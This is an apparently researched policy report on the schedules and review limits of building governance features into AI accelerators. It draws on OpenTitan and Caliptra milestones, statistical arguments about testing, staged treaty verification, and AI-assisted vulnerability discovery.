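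Intel's 2026 security report illustrates the trouble with counting flaws. Intel claims that outside researchers found ten vulnerabilities in AMD's processors released since 2023 and only one in its own. It also says that from 2023 to 2025 AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities than Intel in confidential-computing firmware and seven times as many in the root of trust. Intel is comparing itself with its main rival, and some pages of the report are labelled "Intended for Sales Enablement".

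Intel's report notes that 2023 was the first full year in which AMD published the vulnerabilities it had found internally, so AMD's numbers may reflect greater openness as well as worse security. The counts also depend on what a company accepts as a vulnerability. Intel said it did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM, although both can expose SGX attestation keys. Intel also doesn't compare the two companies' development schedules, so its figures can't show whether haste affected the number of vulnerabilities.

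There is better evidence that a shorter review misses more flaws. Without Google's first review of TDX and NCC Group's review of Caliptra, the serious faults they found would probably have shipped. Simple checks could also have caught the short checksum, the unlimited driver and the unchecked USB input. A government therefore has good reason to keep the review, even without proof that rushed engineers make more mistakes.

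## How long OpenTitan and Caliptra took

Chipmakers rarely publish their schedules, but the teams behind two open-source roots of trust, OpenTitan and Caliptra, have worked largely in public and dated most of their milestones. Their records give a rough idea of how long a new governance feature would take.

OpenTitan's first design, Earl Grey, is a complete security chip that sits beside the main processor on a circuit board. Caliptra is a block that a chipmaker builds into its own processor, accelerator or storage drive. The complete block has about 1.64 million logic gates (Bryankel, 2025, *Caliptra 2.1*). At four transistors a gate, that is about 6.6 million transistors, excluding Caliptra's memory, or less than 0.01% of the number in an H100.

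Both designs are natural starting points for a governance feature because they already check firmware and sign attestations, and any government's experts can read the source code. Caliptra was also designed for data-centre chips, and Nvidia and AMD founded it with Google and Microsoft. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) says these four companies decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. Changing the official design to suit a treaty would therefore require the support of three of the four, all of them American, though anyone can modify their own copy of the code.

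### From tape-out to Chromebook

Google started OpenTitan with lowRISC and other partners in 2018.

| OpenTitan milestone | Date | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | November 2019 | – |
| Design freeze and tape-out | June 2023 | 43 |
| Validated samples | February 2024 | 8 |
| Feature set settled for the production chip | April 2024 | 2 |
| Start of production announced | February 2025 | 10 |
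| Chromebooks on sale with the chip | March 2026 | 13 |

It took 33 months to get from tape-out to a product, and 25 of those months came after the team had validated samples.

OpenTitan's history page almost certainly mislabels its November 2023 entry as "Earl Grey tapeout". The text of the entry describes the early release of another design, Darjeeling, and lowRISC's press release about Darjeeling, *Open Silicon Coalition Rapidly Develops Integrated Secure Execution Environment* (2023), puts the first chip's tape-out in June.

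Even June may be slightly early. Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023) announced on 15 June that the source code was ready for layout and fabrication. Layout usually takes weeks or months, so the factory may have received the finished files later in the summer, which would make the interval a little shorter than 33 months.

Announcements made the chip sound closer to use than it was. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Partnership Makes History as First Open-Source Silicon Project* (2024) said the project had reached "commercial availability", 25 months before the first Chromebooks with the chip. A year later, in *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), Google expected those Chromebooks by the end of 2025 and use in data centres shortly afterwards. Google announced the Chromebooks in March 2026, in *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), and expected the data centres to follow later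 that year. The announcement gave no reason for the delay.

### What the team changed before production

The first chips had known gaps. According to lowRISC's release notes of 29 June 2023, the team waived the normal verification requirements for two blocks, the debug module and the USB interface. The debug module passed only 72% of its tests, and the USB interface passed only 49%. A check on signals that cross between differently clocked parts of the chip had been clean a few days earlier, but last-minute changes brought back 67 errors. The team also left out one requested feature because of the schedule and listed several faults that software would have to work around.

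Google had announced two weeks earlier that tests covered more than 90% of both the individual blocks and the whole design. The release notes give 82% for the debug module and 76% for USB. A government should ask for figures for each block, since a good overall figure can hide a weak one in the part that controls access to secrets.

These gaps were a reasonable risk because the first batch was small and meant for testing. The team then changed the design and taped it out again for production. lowRISC's *Earlgrey PROD M2* lists dozens of changes, including these:

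| Change for the production chip | Reason |
|---|---|
| A stronger generator for the random numbers that hide secrets from side-channel measurements | An attacker might have worked out the old generator's state by trying every possibility |
| Four bits instead of one to switch on the comparison between the processor's two copies | Better resistance to fault injection |
| A complete set of alarms from the block that distributes random numbers | Some alarms had not reached the alarm handler |
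| A repair to a voltage-measuring circuit | It could get stuck in a mode that used too much power |
| More hash functions and key lengths | New features |
| Shared or simpler memory circuits | Smaller chip |

A government in a hurry might have put the February 2024 samples into service, since they worked and the team had validated them. This could have saved up to two years, but the chips would have had weaker protection against side channels and fault injection.

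The ten months from settling the features to announcing production are twice the five months assumed earlier for a respin. In April 2024 the team still had to finish hardening and verifying the design before taping it out, so a respin that only corrects a few faults should be quicker.

### Caliptra's releases and the wait for chips

The Open Compute Project announced Caliptra on 18 October 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Compute Project announces Caliptra, a new standard for trust in hardware* (2022). The partners completed version 1.0 in April 2024, 18 months later. But a Caliptra release contains only a specification and source code, so each chipmaker still has to build the block into a chip, tape it out and test it.

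Google and Microsoft originally aimed to have Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD following soon after, according to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*. By the time version 1.0 was ready, the first chips were due in 2026, according to Shah (2024), *Chip Giants Finalize Specs Baking Security Into Silicon*. That would be 21 to 32 months after the release and about two years later than the original target.

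Caliptra 2.0 is harder to judge because CHIPS Alliance (2025) didn't say when it was finished. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* (2024) lists a planned RTL freeze in October 2024 and a second, after verification, in February 2025. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 in October 2025, eight months after the second planned freeze.

A release can also contain serious faults, such as the one described earlier in the version 2.1 boot ROM. A chipmaker that had already built that ROM into silicon would probably need a respin.

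In October 2024, CHIPS Alliance congratulated AMD, ASPEED and Axiado on integrating Caliptra 1.x into their products, but it didn't name the products or give shipping dates. The clearest named example is a family of Axiado server control chips that offers Caliptra as an option. None of these announcements shows that an AI accelerator with Caliptra is on sale, so a government shouldn't assume that the accelerators it wants to govern already have it.

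### Why an emergency project might differ

Neither project was an emergency. Google wanted a cheaper security chip that suited its products and had a design it could inspect. Laptop schedules probably caused part of the wait between production and the first sales, and a government project wouldn't have to follow them.

OpenTitan's engineers also had to work out how to develop a chip in the open. They created a new method as they went, according to the University of Cambridge, where lowRISC began. A later team can copy the method, along with the tests and documentation.

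On the other hand, Google had shipped devices with dedicated security chips since 2009 and had designed its own, Titan, before it started OpenTitan, so a new team working for a government might be slower. Earl Grey is also a small separate chip, so its engineers didn't have to make it work inside a huge accelerator, and they didn't need two rival governments to approve it.

A governed chip could therefore take either less or more than 33 months. The eight months between tape-out and validated samples are probably the best guide to an emergency project, because they were spent mainly on layout, manufacturing and laboratory work that any new chip needs. Even so, the team went on to redesign the resulting chip.

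### What reuse saves

OpenTitan took about five years to reach its first tape-out. Its second-generation chip, Earl Grey 2, should take much less time. Google had begun work on it by March 2026, and lowRISC (2026) expects design work to continue through the first half of 2027. If the team tapes it out in June 2027, the design will have taken at least 15 months, so reuse will have saved up to three and three-quarter years.

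Reuse shortens the work before tape-out much more than the work after it. Suppose a second design takes 15 months to reach tape-out and then needs the same 33 months as the first to reach a product:

| | Design | Tape-out to product | Total | Share after tape-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 60 months | 33 months | 93 months | 35% |
| Second design | 15 months | 33 months | 48 months | 69% |

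Reuse would cut the total time almost in half, but more than two-thirds of the remaining time would come after tape-out. A government that started from an open design and wanted to go faster would have to find most of the savings in manufacturing, testing and review. On these assumptions, Earl Grey 2 would reach products in about March 2030. If its first silicon were good enough to sell, the team could skip the 12 months that Earl Grey spent between validated samples and production, moving the date to March 2029.

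Darjeeling is the better precedent for a governed accelerator because it is a version of OpenTitan designed to be built into larger chips. The coalition published an early version in November 2023, and one of its members, the chip start-up Rivos, adapted it. According to OpenTitan's list of news coverage, Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had provisioned the block during production of its own chip. OpenTitan's history page lists this as "Darjeeling tapeout", but provisioning needs finished chips, so the tape-out must have come earlier.

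Rivos therefore took at most 23 months to get from a public early version to provisioned silicon. It had an advantage over most chipmakers because it had helped develop the design. Provisioning comes before a product goes on sale, so the 23 months aren't directly comparable with Earl Grey's 33.

### What reuse leaves to do

A project that reuses an open root of trust still has to write and test the governance logic. Caliptra can attest which firmware a chip is running, but a chipmaker would have to add the operation counter or the licence check. Either would be new RTL with no history of use, and the part an owner would be most likely to attack.

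Engineers then have to connect the root of trust to the rest of the chip. For example, Axiado combined Caliptra 1.0 with a circuit that gives each chip a unique identity based on tiny manufacturing differences. It also used its own separate secure block for firmware updates and recovery. Reviewers have to examine these additions and their connections too.

Certification may also require changes to reused parts. To meet FIPS 140-3, ZeroRISC, a company led by OpenTitan's founder, worked with Rivos to add a secure way to erase secrets from OpenTitan's one-time programmable memory, as its *Tidying Up* explains. The engineers had to change the memory's design and verify it again.

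A treaty partner also can't review the whole chip from the public code. OpenTitan's founder, Dominic Rizzo, told Electronic Design's *Open for Business* that the team filled the remaining gaps in Earl Grey with proprietary parts near the end of development, because building them from scratch wasn't worth the trouble. Both governments would need a separate agreement to get access to those parts, and negotiating it could take longer than reading the code.

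Moving a design to a newer manufacturing process requires a new layout and new physical tests, even if the RTL stays the same. Such a move is possible on the processes used for AI accelerators. I-Connect007 reports that Pavona, a collection of open chip designs launched in 2026, includes an integrated root of trust taped out at 3 nanometres. But the public imaging experiments went no smaller than 28 nanometres, so inspectors might not be able to compare a 3-nanometre chip with its design.

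Earl Grey 2 will also move to a new process, and according to its OpenTitan datasheet, resistive memory will replace flash and fuses. Unlike fuses, this kind of memory can normally be rewritten, so reviewers would have to confirm that nobody could rewrite it to restore an old life-cycle state or lower the minimum firmware version. lowRISC plans to recommend Earl Grey 2 for new products only once it is proven in the market. A governance project that can't wait should probably start from the original Earl Grey or Darjeeling, even though they have less support for quantum-resistant cryptography.

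Reuse saves little time in provisioning. Open designs include procedures and sample software, but each maker still needs its own keys and production line.

Sharing designs can also spread a fault. Caliptra already reuses parts of OpenTitan. If a government used one design in its accelerators and the other in separate monitoring devices so that they would fail independently, it could still find the same flaw in both. Reviewers should list the shared parts and examine them first.

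## Which review time can be cut and which cannot

OpenTitan took 25 months to get from validated samples to a product, but its team wasn't working to an emergency deadline. How much faster a government project could go depends mostly on which stages have to wait for others.

| Stage | Has to wait for | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the code and fuzzing the firmware | The source code | Starting before tape-out |
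| Bring-up | First silicon | Tests prepared on emulators, more boards |
| Validation | A chip that starts reliably | More engineers and boards |
| 1,000-hour stress test | Chips from the production line | Very little, but it can run alongside validation |
| Laboratory attacks | A chip that can attest | More benches and samples |
| Respin | A full list of faults | Very little, unless a wiring change is enough |
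| Tests on locked chips, imaging of samples | The final stepping | Automation, more microscopes |
| Provisioning | The final stepping, boot ROM and fuse settings | More stations, a rehearsal on first silicon |
| Report-only trial | Provisioned chips in a data centre | More chips, except for faults that depend on the date |
| Outsiders' search for flaws | Samples, or chips on sale | Free samples and rewards, but the search never ends |

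Money helps with bring-up, validation and laboratory attacks, but each extra dollar buys less. Böhme and Falk (2020, *Fuzzing*) measured this by fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Doubling the number of machines found the same faults in half the time, but finding one more fault in the same time might also require twice as many machines. At that rate, finding ten more would take 2^10 = 1,024 times as many. A well-funded project can therefore find the easy faults quickly and still miss the hard ones.

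Extra money does much less to shorten the 42-day stress test or a respin, in which the factory has to finish each layer of a chip before starting the next.

Outsiders' search for flaws is the hardest stage to plan. The known flaws listed earlier took a median of about four years to surface, which is longer than any emergency schedule allows. A government will therefore have to rely on a new chip while outsiders are still looking for flaws in it.

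### Three schedules

The schedules below are illustrations, and they rest on these assumptions:

- The clock starts when the first packaged chips reach the laboratory. It stops when both governments rely on the reports from a first production batch and switch on any licence check. Equipping a whole fleet takes longer.
- Reviewers have read the RTL and boot ROM before tape-out.
- The stress test runs alongside other work and passes first time. Any repeat after a respin also runs alongside other work.
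- The maker waits for the security results before a respin, so that one respin corrects every known fault. It takes five months.
- Certification holds nothing up, and the two governments have already agreed on laboratories, keys and sampling. Both assumptions are optimistic.

| Stage, in months | Ordinary | Compressed | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring-up | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Validation | 4 | 4 | 2 |
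| Security tests on silicon | 6, after validation | 4, during validation | 2, during validation |
| Locked-chip tests, imaging and acceptance | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Provisioning | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Report-only trial | 3 | 1 | None |
| **Total without a respin** | **20** | **9** | **5** |
| Respin and repeated tests | 5 + 3 | 5 + 2 | 5 + 1 |
| **Total with one respin** | **28** | **16** | **11** |

A planner should use the bottom row because 95% of projects in the 2026 Siemens survey needed at least one respin. The ordinary total of 28 months is close to OpenTitan's 25 months, which also included a redesign.

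Each saving gives up a check:

| Saving | Months | Check given up | Failure it would have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary to compressed** | | | |
| Faster bring-up | 1 | Many repeated power-ons | A block that occasionally stays in reset |
| Security tests during validation | 4 | Attacks on a settled design | A hole opened by a late fix |
| Shorter security tests | 2 | A second team's review | Flaws like the five Google found in TDX 1.5 after Microsoft's review |
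| Shorter locked-chip tests | 1 | Some combinations of debug path and power state | A debug path that opens on a running chip, as in Intel's 2021 flaw |
| Faster provisioning | 1 | The 3,000-chip trial | A station that gets one certificate in 1,000 wrong |
| Shorter report-only trial | 2 | Running for more than 50 days | A millisecond counter that overflows after 49.7 days |
| Fewer repeated tests after a respin | 1 | Retests of unchanged blocks | A timing fault far from the correction |
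| **Compressed to emergency** | | | |
| Shorter validation and security tests | 2 | Late validation, most physical attacks | Rare faults like those IBM found after the third month, or a timing leak like EUCLEAK |
| No imaging | 1 | Comparing chips with the layout | A circuit altered at the factory |
| No report-only trial | 1 | Counting wrongful refusals | A mass lockout like Microsoft's in 2007 |
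| Fewer repeated tests after a respin | 1 | A security retest of the repair | An incomplete repair |

With a respin, the compressed schedule saves 12 months and the emergency schedule another five. The first 12 are better to cut because four of them come from doing two jobs at once, and the maker could use new firmware or corrected records to repair several of the failures missed by cutting the other eight. To save the last five months, the project skips the physical attacks and the imaging, and any fault they would have found stays in the silicon.

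### How little a clean test proves

A team in a hurry will be tempted to argue that the chip has run for weeks without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much this is worth. Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, its failure rate is constant, and nobody has any other evidence about it. Then

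chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%.

Testing many chips at once accumulates chip-hours faster, but a large fleet can match the test total within hours of deployment. If 1,000 chips each run for 1,000 hours without a false lockout, the maker has a million chip-hours of evidence. A fleet of 100,000 chips accumulates that many in ten hours. On this evidence alone, there would be a 50% chance of a false lockout in the first ten hours of enforcement across the fleet.

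Fixing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that occur most often tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. An owner might find such faults by reading the code, but no test programme will run long enough to find many of them.

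Other evidence, such as the maker's record, can raise confidence. If a development method has produced n sound products in n attempts, and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). For a maker that has produced three sound security chips in three attempts, that is 80%, which is encouraging but too low to support a treaty. The formula also assumes that the new chip is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good way to measure how similar two designs are.

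In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the same two researchers stood by the basic message of their earlier work but denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can prove. Faster computers had made very long tests on emulators possible. With such tests, the main doubt is whether the test equipment would detect a wrong answer.

### Deciding when to stop

Reviewers still need a rule for when to stop. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps certify medical devices. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, so the individual researcher decided, mostly from experience.

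Böhme suggests borrowing a method from ecologists, who have to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. The tester sorts the results into different behaviours, such as different parts of the program that an input reached. The Good-Turing estimate is then

chance that the next test shows something new ≈ behaviours seen exactly once / number of tests

Suppose a fuzzer sends 1,000 commands a second to the firmware of a licence check. After an hour it has sent 3.6 million, and 36 behaviours have appeared only once. Dividing 36 by 3.6 million gives an estimated chance of about one in 100,000 that the next test will show a new behaviour. At that rate a new one should appear in under two minutes, so it is far too early to stop. After a week and 605 million commands, suppose only six behaviours have appeared once. The next new one should then take about 28 hours, and most new behaviours are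 harmless. If no test has exposed an error, the estimated chance of a new behaviour is also an upper limit on the chance that the next test will expose one.

The estimate would be useful to require in a review report because it gives a claim like "we tested it for a week" a definite meaning. But it applies only to more tests of the same kind, drawn in the same random way. It doesn't cover flaws the fuzzer can't detect, such as a wrong operation count that causes no crash, and it is of little help in predicting what an attacker who chooses inputs deliberately would find.

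### The attacker needs only one flaw

In 2001 the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, used a simple calculation to explain why attackers have the advantage. He imagined a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Together the bugs turn up at a rate of

1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.001 an hour

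An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year therefore finds one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total. Even with 10,000 times the effort, the defender has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his own inputs give the lower figures used here, which make his argument stronger.

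He saw some ways around this problem. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, so the attacker would need about 100 helpers, though a state could easily provide them. One change, such as a better compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs. The designers could also make the security-critical part small enough for reviewers to find all its bugs.

The last of these is the most promising for a governance feature. If reviewers have an independent 95% chance of finding each flaw, they have a 90% chance of finding every flaw in a design with two, but only a 36% chance in a design with 20. Leaving functions out of the root of trust may therefore help a hurried project more than adding reviewers. A licence check that can also throttle memory, read the clock and accept five kinds of override will take much longer to review than one that can only stop the chip.

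### Testing the shortcuts

**Reusing a reviewed root of trust.** *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests extending OpenTitan or Caliptra to make FlexHEG's separate processor. Small changes to a trusted design are easier to justify than a new design. But reuse mostly shortens the work before first silicon, so it saves little time in the schedules above.

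**Using firmware on existing chips** avoids tape-out, respins and new stress tests, as Fleet Intelligence did. Location checks are the best candidate. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a software system based on signal delay would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. He would use existing operation counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and a separate enclosed processor for treaties. That division seems sensible, because a treaty needs protection against uncooperative owners, and the shortcut gives that up.

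If the maker moves code out of the boot ROM, so that the ROM only checks a signature and starts the next program, it can correct most later mistakes without a respin. Reviewers have to test the update system much more thoroughly, because anyone who controls it controls the feature. Petrie and colleagues suggest that FlexHEG's processor could block the chip unless it installs an update regularly, for example every three months. This would block the chips of owners who refuse updates, but a late or faulty update could also lock out every owner who complies.

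Public bounties bring in people with different habits and tools, and a government can offer them before tape-out if the source code is public. However, they don't establish when the search for flaws is complete. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla examined data on software flaws and couldn't rule out that people keep finding them in a given program at a constant rate for years. If that holds for a governance feature, a month without reported flaws after launch is very weak evidence that few remain. A hostile state that finds a flaw is also unlikely to report it for a reward.

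**Running independent checks at the same time.** Two teams working in parallel take no longer than one, but they find less than simple arithmetic suggests. Suppose each team finds 60% of the flaws. If their successes were independent, together they would find

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%

Suppose half the flaws are easy, with a 90% chance that each team finds them, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Each team still finds 60% on average, but together they find 99% of the easy flaws and 51% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. With 20 flaws, five remain, compared with about three if every flaw were equally hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in software, where programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. The second team should therefore use different methods, such as measuring power use while the first team reads code.

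Review teams from rival governments provide only a partial double check. Anderson points out that an intelligence agency that discovers a flaw may gain more by keeping it quiet. Chinese reviewers would have good reason to report a hidden way for the feature to spy on China, but they might say nothing if they found a way to falsify the operation count. Neither government can therefore count the other's review as a second search for the flaws it fears.

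### Relying on the feature in stages

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) mention another option, setting looser requirements for a system early in its working life. They regard this as a political decision about acceptable risk, and prefer it to claiming more than the tests can prove. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to rely on locks, seals and cameras, and to reveal major flaws before anyone depends on them for a treaty.

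A treaty could use four stages:

1. Inspectors count existing chips and install seals and cameras. Firmware on those chips reports their identity, but the governments rely mainly on the inspectors.
2. The first new chips arrive in report-only mode. Inspectors compare the chips' reports with their own records, and engineers count the licence check's false alarms.
3. Once the disagreements and false alarms fall below agreed limits, the governments accept the reports as their main evidence, and inspections become random.
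4. The governments switch on enforcement for 1,000 chips, and later for the rest, with a long grace period.

This gives the governments some verification from the first month, which removes much of the reason to choose the emergency schedule, but it doesn't make the chip ready any sooner. It also requires more inspectors, and the owner has to let them in.

A trial that finds no problems is good evidence about accidents, because faulty clocks and servers fail whether or not anyone is watching. It is poor evidence about attacks, because an owner who has found a flaw would do best to wait to exploit it until the inspectors leave. The governments should therefore keep random inspections even after years of matching reports, and agree in advance on how to return to an earlier stage if someone discloses a serious flaw.

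### Does AI shorten the review?

Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, which presents the 2026 Siemens survey, reports that 82.8% of the 604 participants used AI in verification beyond trials and pilots, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly. The main uses were finding the causes of faults, writing tests and measuring what the tests cover. The survey counts older machine learning and optimisation as AI, so the 82.8% figure doesn't show how many participants use a language model to read their RTL. Almost all the chip projects in the survey still needed a respin, so planners have no grounds yet for removing a respin from the schedule.

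AI tools have made much clearer progress at finding security flaws. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed a flaw in EDK II, the open-source code behind most server firmware. Since April 2008, its code for starting a computer over a network had mishandled one kind of error message, and this could corrupt memory before the operating system loaded. IlSoftware.it's *Secure Boot, Google e Anthropic scoprono una falla UEFI* reports that Google found the flaw independently with its Gemini models. According to Faisal's (2026) *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, Anthropic says that maintainers had revised the code four times and that auditors and fuzzing projects had missed the flaw. A test that sent malformed error messages of this kind during start-up could have caught it.

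Fixing the machines is slower. The EDK II project has accepted a fix, but each manufacturer has to adapt it to its own products, and Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines. If the same kind of mistake were in a boot ROM, nobody could fix it, even after AI had found it.

The best public figures on time come from the security company Forescout, which used Claude models to examine ten pieces of networking software. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) reports about 10 hours of automated analysis and 80 hours of checking, compared with roughly nine months for an earlier manual analysis. The saving is large, but the comparison overstates it somewhat because the 90 hours exclude building the system, seven of the ten targets had been studied before, and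 the earlier project covered more software. The models cost at most about $2,300 to run.

The system produced 312 candidate flaws. Testing and review confirmed 99 of them, including 66 that were new. It rediscovered only 33 (40%) of the 82 known flaws used for comparison. It did best with memory errors and worse with mistakes of logic or design, such as predictable values that should have been random. ROCA and the YubiKey fault were both failures of randomness, so a government that replaced expert reviewers with a tool like this could miss the flaws that matter most for an attestation key. Software without source code cost about six times as much to inspect and took twice as long, which is another reason to demand the source.

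Results on chip designs are newer and more limited. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes AI agents that found previously unknown security bugs in the firmware and RTL of production roots of trust, and reproduced them with each project's own tests. Reproducing a bug this way saves reviewers from chasing false alarms. In *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026), a language model recognised known types of weakness in RTL but also raised false alarms about sound modules. In two tests it found the right flaw but couldn't repair it after several attempts.

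*Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) suggests a more modest use of language models. A model analysed the blocks that hold keys, life-cycle states and debug controls, and wrote a rule of expected behaviour for each suspected bug. Engineers can test these rules with ordinary tools, so they don't have to rely on the model's judgement.

Many accelerators combine several pieces of silicon in one package. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) finds no dedicated AI security tools for such packages, and says current tools don't account for the connections between the pieces or the different companies that may supply them. Human reviewers will probably have to do most of the security review of these packages for now.

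If AI halved the time for bring-up, validation, security tests and repeated tests, the compressed schedule with one respin would fall from 16 months to 12.5. If AI reduced those stages to nothing, nine months would still remain, five of them for the respin. The real total would be higher because physical attacks and measurements would still take time. AI is therefore most valuable before tape-out, where finding one boot ROM flaw could save the five months a respin takes.

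Attackers can use the same tools, and Forescout deliberately tested generally available models on a limited budget. In a large, flawed design, equal progress helps the attacker. If AI makes both sides in Anderson's example ten times as productive, the attacker finds ten bugs a year and the defender finds just under 10% of the total. On average, the defender then misses about nine of the attacker's ten bugs, where it used to miss one.

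A small root of trust could reverse this, because before the chip ships, reviewers could find nearly all the flaws their tools can detect. They also see the source code first and can still change it. But their advantage doesn't last. A boot ROM may pass an AI review in 2027, and in 2031 an owner who has had the chip for years may examine it with a much better model. Repeating the review with each new generation of models would at least give the governments a chance to learn of a flaw when the owner does.
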